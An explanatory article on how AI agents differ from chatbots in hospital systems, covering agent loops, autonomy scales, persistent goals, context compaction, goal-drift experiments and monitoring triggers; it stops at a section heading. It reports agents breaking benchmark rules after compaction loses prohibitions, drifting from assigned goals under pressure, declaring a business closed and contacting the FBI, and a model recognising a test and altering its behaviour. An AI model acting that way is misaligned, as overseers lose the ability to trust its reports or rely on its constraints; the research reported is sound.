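# How AI agents differ from generative chatbots: holding goals, monitoring data and acting on hospital systems

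## What separates an agent from a chatbot?

A generative chatbot produces text or other content in reply to a prompt, then waits for the next one. An AI agent receives a goal, chooses an action toward it and uses the result to choose the next one, until it finishes, stops or hands the work to a person. Both usually run on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from very large amounts of text and produces a reply piece by piece from the text it receives. The word "agent" is decades older than these models, but it became popular only recently. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, dates a sharp rise in Google searches for the term to November 2024 and notes that a February 2026 report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists around ten definitions.

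Most work in a hospital passes through the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patient data and lets staff order tests, book visits and document care. A chatbot can explain a result from the record or draft a letter about it, while an agent with access to the same record might order the follow-up test.

### What happens when a chatbot answers

An LLM processes text in short pieces, mostly words and parts of words. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker for the end of the reply. Training fixes the model's internal settings, and answering a question does not change them, so the model retains nothing of the exchange after replying.

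Users rarely notice that the model retains nothing between calls. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which blood pressure drugs suit a patient with gout, and then types "and if she is pregnant?" The model can process the second question correctly only because the chat program resends the whole conversation with the new line at the end. The length of that conversation is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account in one call. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 could handle only about 4,000 words, while recent models take in millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The memory features added to ChatGPT from February 2024 work on the same principle, with the program storing notes about the user and including them in the text it sends.

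A chatbot produces text and leaves everything else to the person using it. When a clerk asks a chatbot for a letter to a patient, the clerk still runs the loop of reading and correcting the draft, sending it, waiting for an answer, checking the calendar and typing the next prompt. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) distinguishes chatbots from agents on this basis, since people using a chatbot remain responsible for the orchestration, the decisions and the follow-up.

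### The agent loop

An agent moves that loop into software. In outline, the two programs look like this:

```
CHATBOT
  wait for a message
  reply = model(conversation + message)
  show the reply, then wait again

AGENT
  goal  = "book a colonoscopy for this referral"
  state = the referral
  repeat, up to a fixed number of steps:
      action = model(goal + state + list of tools)
      if action is "finished" or "hand over":  stop
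      result = run(action)
      state  = state + action + result
  if the steps run out:  stop and alert a person
```

In both a chatbot and an agent, the model takes in text and produces text. In an agent, that text can include a tool call, a structured request such as the name of a slot-finding function with the procedure and the clinic filled in. The model cannot open a calendar itself, so the harness, the software around the model, carries out the request in the scheduling program and adds the result to the model's next input. If the clinic has no free slot, that input includes this fact, and the model can choose to try another clinic.

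According to *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that the AI company Anthropic first published in December 2024, an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at every step so that it can judge its progress by the actual results of its actions. The guide also recommends stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of steps, since a model that misreads an error message could otherwise repeat the same failing request for a long time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents more briefly as "models using tools in a loop" at a company workshop.

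A model's name therefore doesn't show whether a product is an agent. In *Mind The Gap*, a critique of legal definitions, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that a state-of-the-art LLM that only generates text has "zero agency", whereas a smaller, older model in a loop with permission to write to a database is highly agentic. Schneider's definition, by contrast, requires complex reasoning, including planning and reflection, and much of that ability resides in the model. Osmond and Jego have the better test for classifying a system, but Schneider's emphasis on reasoning helps to explain why useful agents did not appear earlier. Early models such as GPT-3 could use tools only in a rudimentary way, and a system whose model often picks the wrong tool may still be an agent, but it isn't a useful one.

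### One referral, three systems

*Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, October 2026) illustrates the difference with a referral for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel that the patient has to prepare for at home. The article was written for the EHR Association, a trade group of health record software companies.

The chatbot, or "generative assistant" in the paper's wording, drafts a scheduling message. A staff member has to notice the referral, ask for the draft, send it and handle any reply.

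The agent in the example, by contrast, identifies the eligible patient, verifies the required information, contacts the patient, offers available slots, books one and triggers the preparation instructions. A person gets involved only if the agent escalates something.

Roberts and Kowalczyk leave out a system between these two that many hospitals would recognise. Anthropic calls it a workflow, in which LLMs and tools follow a path that programmers laid down in code. A fixed workflow for the referral might begin when it arrives in the EHR. The code sends the referral letter to an LLM, which extracts the patient's details and the reason for the examination. If the date of birth is missing, the code stops the process. Otherwise, it sends the patient a standard message with three free slots and passes the reply to an LLM, which sorts it into "accepts", "declines" or "other". If the answer is "accepts",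 the code books the slot. The LLM carries out two of these steps but doesn't choose what happens next.

Now suppose the patient replies, "Thursday is fine, but I take warfarin, does that matter?" It does, because warfarin is a blood thinner. The chatbot does nothing until somebody pastes the message into it. The fixed workflow does well if its programmers foresaw questions about medicines and routed them to a nurse. If they did not, the LLM may sort the message under "accepts" and the code will book Thursday. An agent could look up the medication list, hold the Thursday slot and send the question to a nurse, though no programmer wrote that sequence. Unless the harness prevents it, the agent could also answer the question itself and get it wrong.

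The workflow and the agent can both start without a prompt and change the calendar. Acting on hospital systems therefore separates the chatbot from the other two, but not an agent from ordinary automation with an LLM inside. That distinction depends on whether the model or the programmer picks the next step. An auditor can read the workflow's code and list every path it might take. For the agent, the auditor can list the tools and permissions but not the order in which the model will use them, which is why Osmond and Jego call its intermediate actions inherently unforeseeable for the developer.

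That flexibility has drawbacks, because agents cost more to run and an early error can compound through later steps. Anthropic's guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability and consistency matter, and reserves agents for problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps. According to the guide, a single well-prepared call to the model is enough for many applications. A clinic whose referrals nearly all follow the same course would have good reason to prefer a workflow.

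### Definitions that disagree

In September 2025 Willison, who had been collecting definitions of "agent", thought people might finally agree on the word's meaning widely enough for it to be useful. A year later Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition. The two largest developers of such systems define them differently. OpenAI defines an agent by its result, as a system that independently accomplishes tasks for someone, while Anthropic defines it by control, as an LLM that directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent argue that users are confused too, citing a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to issue a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

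The classical account predates LLMs by a generation. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, gave four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative toward a goal and does not only respond.

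A chatbot arguably has two of these properties. It converses with people, and it is also reactive, since Wooldridge and Jennings allowed a user at a screen to count as the environment. But it does not take initiative. In one of their imagined scenes from the future, an email arrives to say that a conference has accepted the user's paper, and a digital assistant begins, unprompted, to look into travel arrangements. The assistant summarizes the options but leaves the booking to the user. Wooldridge and Jennings called this set of properties the weak notion of agency, as distinct from a stronger usage that describes software in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They also warned that without some discussion of its meaning, "agent" might become a "noise" term.

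Recent medical definitions of an agent differ mainly in how strict they are. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 223 studies, counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features: execution in several steps, with earlier outputs influencing later ones; calls to outside tools or databases as needed; task-related memory kept across steps; or coordination among several roles or modules. It classified systems by their design, not by the model inside them, and excluded single answers to medical questions. This broad definition suits a survey meant to be comprehensive, but it also includes systems that make very few choices for themselves.

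*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) uses a much stricter definition. Its clinical agent continuously perceives patient data, reasons with medical knowledge, plans and executes (or proposes) actions, and learns from feedback, all under explicit goals and constraints. The paper requires all of these because kidney care lasts for years, and a system that runs only when someone types a question cannot follow a slow decline. In the paper's comparison, chatbots lack persistent goals, the authority to act and any formal learning from outcomes. The paper is a roadmap and describes what such systems should be more than what hospitals already have.

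Writers also disagree about what "agentic AI" means. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, use "AI agent" for a single system that uses tools for a well-defined task and "agentic AI" for several specialised agents that divide a larger goal among themselves. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* makes much the same distinction. Osmond and Jego reject it, arguing that one system with tools and a goal already has everything that makes agents risky, and that coordination among several is an advanced feature of some designs. Roberts and Kowalczyk also use "agentic AI" for a single loop, and Anthropic's term "agentic systems" includes even fixed workflows. Because the phrase has at least three incompatible meanings, a hospital that reads it in a brochure should ask the seller which one is meant.

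Applied to the colonoscopy referral, the accounts give different verdicts on the same software:

| Account | The fixed workflow | An agent that a clerk starts for one referral |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Doubtful, since it shows little initiative | Agent |
| Anthropic | Not an agent, but an "agentic system" | Agent |
| Xu and colleagues | Agent, since the LLM's sorting of the reply affects the next step | Agent |
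| Sapkota and colleagues | Not an agent | "AI agent", not "agentic AI" |
| Thongprayoon and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent, since it does not follow patient data continuously |

### Levels of autonomy, and whether the difference is one of kind

Other researchers avoid the yes-or-no question and use a scale. The idea comes from the study of human operators and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea, and points to the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after the role left to the user:

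1. Operator: the user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent plan together and share out the work.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it needs consent in specified situations.
5. Observer: the user can only watch.

Feng and colleagues hold the model and the tools constant across levels of autonomy. Their example agent receives one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the first level, it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At the third, it writes the research plan, and the user can ask for changes but cannot take over. In this account, the developer decides how much autonomy an agent has, and even a very capable agent can have little. The colonoscopy agent of Roberts and Kowalczyk would sit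 near the fourth level.

Lassiter and Bent also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intentional actions and which depends on the tools available. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day, with access only to a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. A hospital equivalent might be a program that constantly recalculates a risk score but cannot act on it. An agent that can order any drug in the pharmacy but has to ask a doctor before each order would have high agency and low autonomy. A single score for "how agentic" a system is would hide this difference, which matters a great deal to patients. They therefore measure "agenticness" along five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

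The scales do not match each other either, so "level 2" is only clear when the scale is named. Schneider's runs from 0 to 4, with generative AI at level 1 and the first agents at level 2. A scale from a French government advisory council, which Darous describes, also has five levels but starts with software that reproduces predefined rules.

Osmond and Jego object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that an agent differs from a chatbot in structure, because its builders replaced a single pass through the model with a loop that can call tools. They also worry that if regulators reserve the term "agent" for the top levels of some scale, a single model with a loop and tools will escape the rules although it already carries the risk.

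Osmond and Jego's argument about how the systems are built is sound, but the distinction between agent and chatbot is less clear than they suggest. A chatbot that runs one web search before it answers has made a tool call and read the result, so it has gone through the loop once. In one pattern that Anthropic classifies under "workflows", a central LLM decides on the subtasks and delegates them, which looks much like choosing the next step. Osmond and Jego's own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

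The two views conflict less when they are applied to different properties of a system. Whether the model chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones is close to a yes-or-no question, which an engineer can answer from the code. A hospital can adjust the other properties by degrees, including how long the system runs alone, which tools it has and when it must ask for permission. Roberts and Kowalczyk are referring to these adjustable properties when they call agentic AI a spectrum and expect most of the near-term value to come from narrowly bounded systems.

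### Which abilities does a product have?

Oracle Health, whose EHR many US hospitals use, sells a product called Clinical AI Agent. The product was formerly called the "Clinical Digital Assistant", as Oracle (2024) noted when announcing its second version. That version brought newer generative AI, but it is unclear from either name what the software can do on its own.

Oracle's software listens during an appointment and drafts the clinical note. In February 2026, it also began using the conversation to draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up appointments, drawing on the patient's order history and the physician's habits (Oracle, 2026). The physician reviews and approves these orders. Features added in August, described in another release (Oracle, 2026), cover billing codes, dictation and chart review, and clinicians still review, edit and sign the documentation.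 *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a version for nurses that followed in September and enters dictated vital signs and fluid measurements in the proper fields of the record.

The functions in these announcements serve the current visit or shift, and none requires the product to pursue a goal into the next week, such as making sure that the patient had the scan. The product takes in speech during an appointment, which is a kind of sensing, but this differs from monitoring a patient's laboratory values overnight without being prompted. It also prepares changes, such as orders that take effect after a physician approves them. The nurse's version comes closest to writing in the record by itself, but it enters what a nurse has just dictated.

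In its overview of its wider range of health agents, Oracle uses the present tense for summarising charts and drafting notes. It says the product "is planned to" track referrals until they are complete, follow a patient's readiness for discharge and draft requests for prior authorization (the approval a US insurer must give before certain treatments). Tracking referrals and following readiness for discharge would need a goal that lasts for days and attention to data that nobody has asked about.

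The Clinical AI Agent probably counts as an agent by the criteria of Xu and colleagues, since it consults earlier orders before it drafts new ones. If Oracle's agents share context and work together, as the company states, they would also meet Sapkota and colleagues' definition of "agentic AI". Thongprayoon and colleagues would first require continuous perception and a standing clinical objective. A buyer who settled on one of these definitions would still not know what the system does on the ward overnight.

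The abilities come apart in other software too. A conventional EHR alert watches laboratory values all night, but it follows preset thresholds and pursues no aim. The research agent that Feng and colleagues describe can work on one request for a long time and alter nothing except its own document. A booking script changes the calendar and has no goal beyond its next line of code. For any product with "agent" in its name, then, there are three things to find out, and a yes to one is no evidence for the others:

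- Does it hold a goal, stored somewhere outside the model so that it outlasts a single call?
- Does it watch data unprompted, with a trigger (a clock time or a data event) that starts the model when no person has typed anything?
- Can it change anything, through FHIR (the standard interface by which programs read and write health records) or by some other route, and does a person have to approve the change first?

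## How does an agent hold a goal over time?

An LLM retains nothing between calls, so an agent can pursue a goal for a week only if its harness stores the goal and includes it in the model's input each time. The goal is usually ordinary text and data: standing instructions, a task list, the stored state of the case, the time of the next check and a condition for stopping. A goal that stays in force over many steps or sessions is called a persistent goal.

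A chatbot program may save notes from past conversations, but the notes have no deadlines attached, and the program does nothing with them until the user types again. Suppose a nurse mentions to a chatbot that a patient needs a blood test within a week. If she next opens the chatbot nine days later, any reminder will come two days too late.

Training also gives a model tendencies of its own. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, a study of whether agents keep to their goals, distinguish goals given in a prompt from "intrinsic" goals that a model acquires in training. They tested only goals from prompts, since agents usually receive their goals as written instructions. Some models tend to give up too soon. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on research and programming tasks that last for hours. To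 keep agents from stopping early on one benchmark, the harness responded to any reply without a tool call by adding a message that told the model it had plenty of time left and should take the next step.

### A repeat blood test within seven days

A patient goes home from hospital with a new blood pressure drug, ramipril, which can raise the potassium in the blood to a dangerous level. The doctor gives an agent this instruction: make sure this discharged patient has a repeat blood test within seven days. On day 0 the harness might store the following record:

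```
GOAL          Repeat potassium and kidney function within 7 days
WHY           Ramipril started in hospital; potassium 4.8 at discharge
SET BY        Discharging doctor, day 0
DEADLINE      Day 7, 17:00
DONE WHEN     A result from a new sample is in the EHR
              AND a clinician has acknowledged it
CANCEL IF     Doctor withdraws the request, patient dies, or patient
              is readmitted and the ward takes over the test
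LIMITS        Give no advice about medicines
              Phone the daughter; do not text the patient
HAND OVER TO  Discharge nurse
STATUS        Test booked for day 3, 09:00
NEXT CHECK    Day 3, 18:00
LOG           Day 0: goal created, test booked
```

Between day 0 and day 3, no model is running for this patient at all. At 18:00 on day 3 a timer starts the harness, which loads the record, adds the list of tools and any new entries from the EHR, and calls the model. After each action, the harness writes the outcome and a new check time into the record, and then it ends the session. Only the last few lines change over the week:

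| | Day 0 | Day 3, 18:00 | Day 7, 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the EHR holds | Discharge summary, order for the test | No sample; patient missed the appointment | New result: potassium 5.9, unread |
| Action | Book the test | Phone the daughter, book again | Alert the discharge nurse |
| Status | Booked for day 3 | Booked for day 7, 09:00 | Result in, nobody has acknowledged it |
| Next check | Day 3, 18:00 | Day 7, 15:00 | Day 7, 15:30 |

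The "done when" line determines when the agent stops working on the case. If it had read "test booked", the agent would have finished on day 0 and nobody would have noticed the missed appointment. If it had required only a test result, the agent would have closed the case on day 7, even though no clinician had seen the high potassium result.

The goal should end when a clinician acknowledges the result, or when one of the events under "cancel if" occurs. Without such a list, an agent could keep phoning the family of a patient who has died. But if day 7 passes without a sample, the patient needs the test more than before, so the harness should mark the goal overdue and keep it open until the nurse accepts the case. If another doctor stops the ramipril on day 4, the agent should ask a clinician whether the test is still necessary.

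A well-designed harness would let the model change the status, next check and log in the record, but let only staff change the goal, deadline and limits. Otherwise, a model that has misread the case could rewrite its own instructions, and every later call would use the wrong ones.

### What compaction removes

The record for one blood test is short, but over a long session an agent accumulates every message, tool call and result in its context. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries, describes this context as the agent's working state, which includes constraints and unfinished subgoals. When the text nears the limit of the context window, typically at 90 to 95 per cent, the harness asks the model for a summary, discards the older text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Developers also use compaction because models become less accurate as their input grows,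 even when it still contains all the relevant facts.

Bad timing alone can make a summary fail. In one example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a summary made at a fixed interval interrupted a web search and erased four facts the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess. Summaries can also lose instructions. *CompactionRL* (2026), which trains models to summarise their own work, calls for summaries that cover the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. The list is sensible for continuing the work, but it has no obvious place for things the agent must not do.

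Salle and colleagues measured how often such rules disappear. One of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, gives an agent a finished program that it can run but not read, and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. The prompt contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness explicitly prompted the model to include constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that drops out does not return.

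On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Newer models may well do better, although Salle and colleagues could not separate the effect of better summaries from that of training with longer context windows. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the results do not show that forgetting a rule leads an agent to break it.

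The task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed no matter how early the harness compacted the context. An agent can reread its own files to see what it has built, but the rules existed only in the text that the summary replaced. A hospital that checked only whether its agent completed tasks could therefore miss the loss of those rules.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They extracted 269 instructions, of which the next summary preserved 81 per cent. It lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone and 36 per cent of those about how to work.

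Other estimates are worse. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints in a conversation of 88 turns and found that 46 per cent survived three rounds of summarising. Salle and colleagues also cite a test by Wang and colleagues in which instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived only about 17 per cent of the time, mostly with open-weight models and simulated compaction. These studies used different models and counted different kinds of instruction, so none of the figures would transfer directly to a hospital. In all of them, though, instructions were lost without warning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, offers a plausible explanation. A method that keeps whatever is relevant to the task may drop a prohibition that never comes up until the agent violates it.

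"Phone the daughter; do not text the patient" is an instruction of this type. The obvious way to protect it is to have the harness reload the stored record word for word after every compaction, so that the limits never depend on a summary. Saving a copy for the model to look up is weaker protection. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history in a file and told the model where to find it, task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

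### When another aim takes over

An agent can also drift from a goal that is still in its context. Arike and colleagues tested this in a simulated investment firm, where a model managed a portfolio through a series of trading quarters. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed for the opposite, in this case profit, without ever directly ordering a change. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, and compared every test with a baseline run without pressure:

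```
share = money put into stocks that fit the goal / money available
drift = share in the baseline run - share in the test run
        (0 if the result is negative)
```

An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the "one and only" and told the model to ignore the other goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

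Forceful wording was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In a second experiment, the model was told to pursue profit for a while to help achieve the emissions goal later, then switch back. This tested whether a subgoal replaces the goal it was meant to serve. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Models were generally worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

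To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so the distance between the instructions and the decision explained little of it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples, as it would if the model were copying the pattern of its earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. In the blood test example, such copying could make an eleventh "no result yet, wait" more likely after ten identical log entries, even with the deadline clearly visible.

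Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. The standard versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Something similar could happen if a hospital changes models in the middle of a case, or passes a case from one agent to another with the full history attached. Passing on the stored record and verified facts instead of the full history would carry over less of the earlier agent's behavior.

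The same study tested what happens when a later message contradicts the original instructions. The standing instructions set the profit goal, and a user message directly after them asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the newer message. Sticking to the original goal in this test did not predict resistance to drift, since Qwen3-235B did relatively well here but badly after the takeover.

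Menon and colleagues also built a version set in an emergency department. The agent's goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in the queue, but it received messages from the administration urging it to rank by medical need, and critically ill patients died as the test went on. They measured drift as the number of patient pairs in the wrong order under the agent's goal, divided by the number that could have been. Most of the newer models kept drift low, and most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Low drift here, however, means the agent kept ranking patients by insurance while sicker people died. The experiment measures obedience to a stored goal, whether or not the goal is good, so a hospital needs staff who can see the goal and withdraw it if it is bad.

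### Running a business for a simulated year

The drift experiments offer an agent two clear options at each step, whereas *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model could keep an ordinary business going. Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order by email, restock, set prices and collect the cash, none of which is hard on its own. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens, but the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens at each step. It had a notepad and two databases for older information.

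Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs that went off course. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also acted as if ten days without sales would end the simulation, when the actual rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, and when the daily fee was still charged, it tried to contact the FBI.

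Sonnet gave up in that run, but an agent that declares success too early makes a similar error, because it relies on its own account of events without checking what actually happened. In the blood test case, code could prevent this by searching the EHR for a result and keeping the goal open until it finds one. More storage would not necessarily have helped Sonnet. It wrote long daily summaries in its notepad and never retrieved them, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

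Current models stay on task much longer. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harder version of its original test, simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, but gives models better tools for notes and reminders. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas all models in the original became much less active after about 120 days. GPT-6 Astra leads the *Vending-Bench 2* ranking with an average of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

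The final balance is a poor measure of how well a model holds a goal, since it also depends on bargaining and willingness to take risks. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with machines at several sites, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2*, which leaves plenty of room for better business decisions. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came twelfth. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognised the test, recalled details from the published paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It placed only small orders and missed the wholesale prices. Claude still remembered its goal, but its suspicion affected how it pursued it.

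Results so far are worse in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial with real money in which models invent businesses and try to sell to actual customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is too short to test persistence, and few human founders would have made a profit by then either.

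### Memory across years of patient records

A hospital agent needs a patient's history as well as its own goal. To judge a potassium of 5.9, it may need results from an admission two years ago. *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "agentic operating system" for hospitals that stores both in documents. The system builds on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with lasting memory and a "heartbeat", a schedule that starts agents at set times.

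In this design, patients, doctors and other staff each have a separate agent, and the agents communicate only through shared documents. After a discharge, for example, the patient's agent adds a daily page of readings and symptoms. The doctor's agent reads the recent pages at its next scheduled run. If blood pressure has risen for five days, it writes a follow-up request into the care plan, which prompts a scheduling agent to book a visit. The goal of following up this patient is stored in the care plan, so it persists regardless of which agent is running. The operating system's file permissions determine which agent may write to which document, so these limits hold even if a model doesn't follow its instructions.

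The memory is organized like a paper chart with a table of contents at every level. Each patient has a folder, which contains a folder for each admission. Every folder has a "manifest", a short file that describes its contents. To answer a question, the model reads the patient's manifest to choose the relevant admissions, then reads their manifests to choose documents. The usual alternative, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), cuts documents into passages and retrieves those whose numerical representations are closest to that of the question. RAG can easily confuse two similar laboratory reports from different years.

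Yang and colleagues compared the methods on the de-identified records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital, which covered 814 admissions and 6,991 documents. They wrote 300 questions: 100 that needed a single document, 100 that needed two or three from one admission, and 100 that spanned several admissions. One of these last questions was how a patient's lactate had changed between brain surgery and a later readmission for infection. The stronger of the two RAG systems could limit its search to one admission if the question named it. Recall is the share of the necessary documents that a method retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved documents that were necessary.

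| | Manifests | RAG with admission filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, one document | 0.870 | 0.960 |
| Recall, one admission | 0.913 | 0.967 |
| Recall, several admissions | 0.846 | 0.701 |
| Recall, all questions | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Precision, all questions | 0.779 | 0.352 |

The manifests helped with questions that spanned several care episodes, but the simpler method found more of the necessary documents when they all came from one admission. Even on the multi-episode questions, the manifest system found every necessary document in only 53 of 100 cases. It also retrieved more documents for these questions, an average of 13.0 against the simpler method's 9.6, which accounts for some of its lead.

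The test may also favour the manifests because the same LLM, Kimi K2.5, wrote them, used them to draft the questions and identify the correct documents, navigated the records and graded the answers. Documents that the manifests described badly were probably less likely to count as correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from using a single model and call for review by clinicians.

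They tested only the retrieval of documents, not the follow-up after discharge. The design also assumes that patient data begin in its own folders, whereas hospitals keep them in an existing EHR. The paper does not cover how to keep the two synchronized. If the laboratory files the new potassium result in the EHR and the agent's folder does not receive it, the agent will keep following up on a blood test that the patient has already had.

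## How does an agent keep watch on data?

An LLM processes data only when it is called. A patient's blood pressure can fall for an hour without affecting the model if no text about it reaches the model. When a product offers "continuous" monitoring, another program checks the data or waits for a message, and calls the model when a set condition holds. The harness writes the prompt for that call. How fast the agent reacts, what it misses and how often it interrupts staff depend largely on the trigger.

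### What starts the model

The simplest trigger is a clock. In polling, the harness checks the record for new data at fixed intervals. With hourly polling, a result that arrives at 10:01 waits until 11:00. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but require more queries. Slower work, such as Stanford's daily screening of surgical patients or the review of patient panels at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, does not need a check every 15 minutes.

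Hospital systems also send each other messages about events. When a laboratory files a result, its software usually sends a message in the decades-old HL7 version 2 format, and the EHR sends similar messages when staff admit, move or discharge someone. A harness that receives these messages can start the model within seconds of a new potassium result. The drawback is that hospitals use the format in slightly different ways, and somebody has to build and maintain each connection.

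FHIR Subscriptions do the same job through the newer standard. The developer registers a request with the hospital's FHIR server, such as a request to notify a given address whenever any patient on a list has a new laboratory result. When a matching record appears, the server sends a notification containing either the full result or only its identifier. In the second case, the harness fetches the result under its normal access permissions. The server can also send a message at regular intervals when there are no new records, so the harness can tell a lack of new records from a broken connection.

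CDS Hooks, a standard for clinical decision support, depends on a clinician using the record. When a doctor opens a chart or signs an order, the EHR calls an outside service, which returns a "card" with advice, a suggested order or a link. This suits drug interaction warnings but not overnight monitoring, because if nobody opens a patient's chart between midnight and six, the service returns no card for that patient in those hours.

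None of these triggers has to start the LLM directly. A hospital can put a rule, such as "potassium above 5.5", or a small predictive model between the data and the LLM. This filter needs little computing power and runs on every check, while the LLM reads only the few cases the filter selects.

### A test result that never arrives

The agent that follows the discharged patient on ramipril needs both events and timers:

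| What happens | Does the harness receive a message? | What starts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory files a potassium result | Yes | The result message |
| The patient is back in hospital | Yes | The admission message |
| Another doctor stops the ramipril | Usually | The change to the medication order |
| The patient misses the appointment | Only if a clerk records it | The timer on day 3, 18:00 |
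| The deadline passes without a sample | No | The timer on day 7, 17:00 |

A laboratory only sends messages about samples it receives, so it sends nothing if a sample was never taken. An agent that waited only for results would then stay idle past the deadline. When the timer goes off, the harness searches the EHR for a sample and calls the model if it finds none.

A timer alone would be slow to pick up a new result that arrives between checks. Suppose the laboratory files the dangerous potassium result of 5.9 at 11:00 on day 7, and the next scheduled check is at 15:00. The agent would not see the result for four hours, whereas a subscription would start the agent at once. The scheduled check is still worth keeping alongside a subscription in case a message goes missing.

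### 38,400 checks a day

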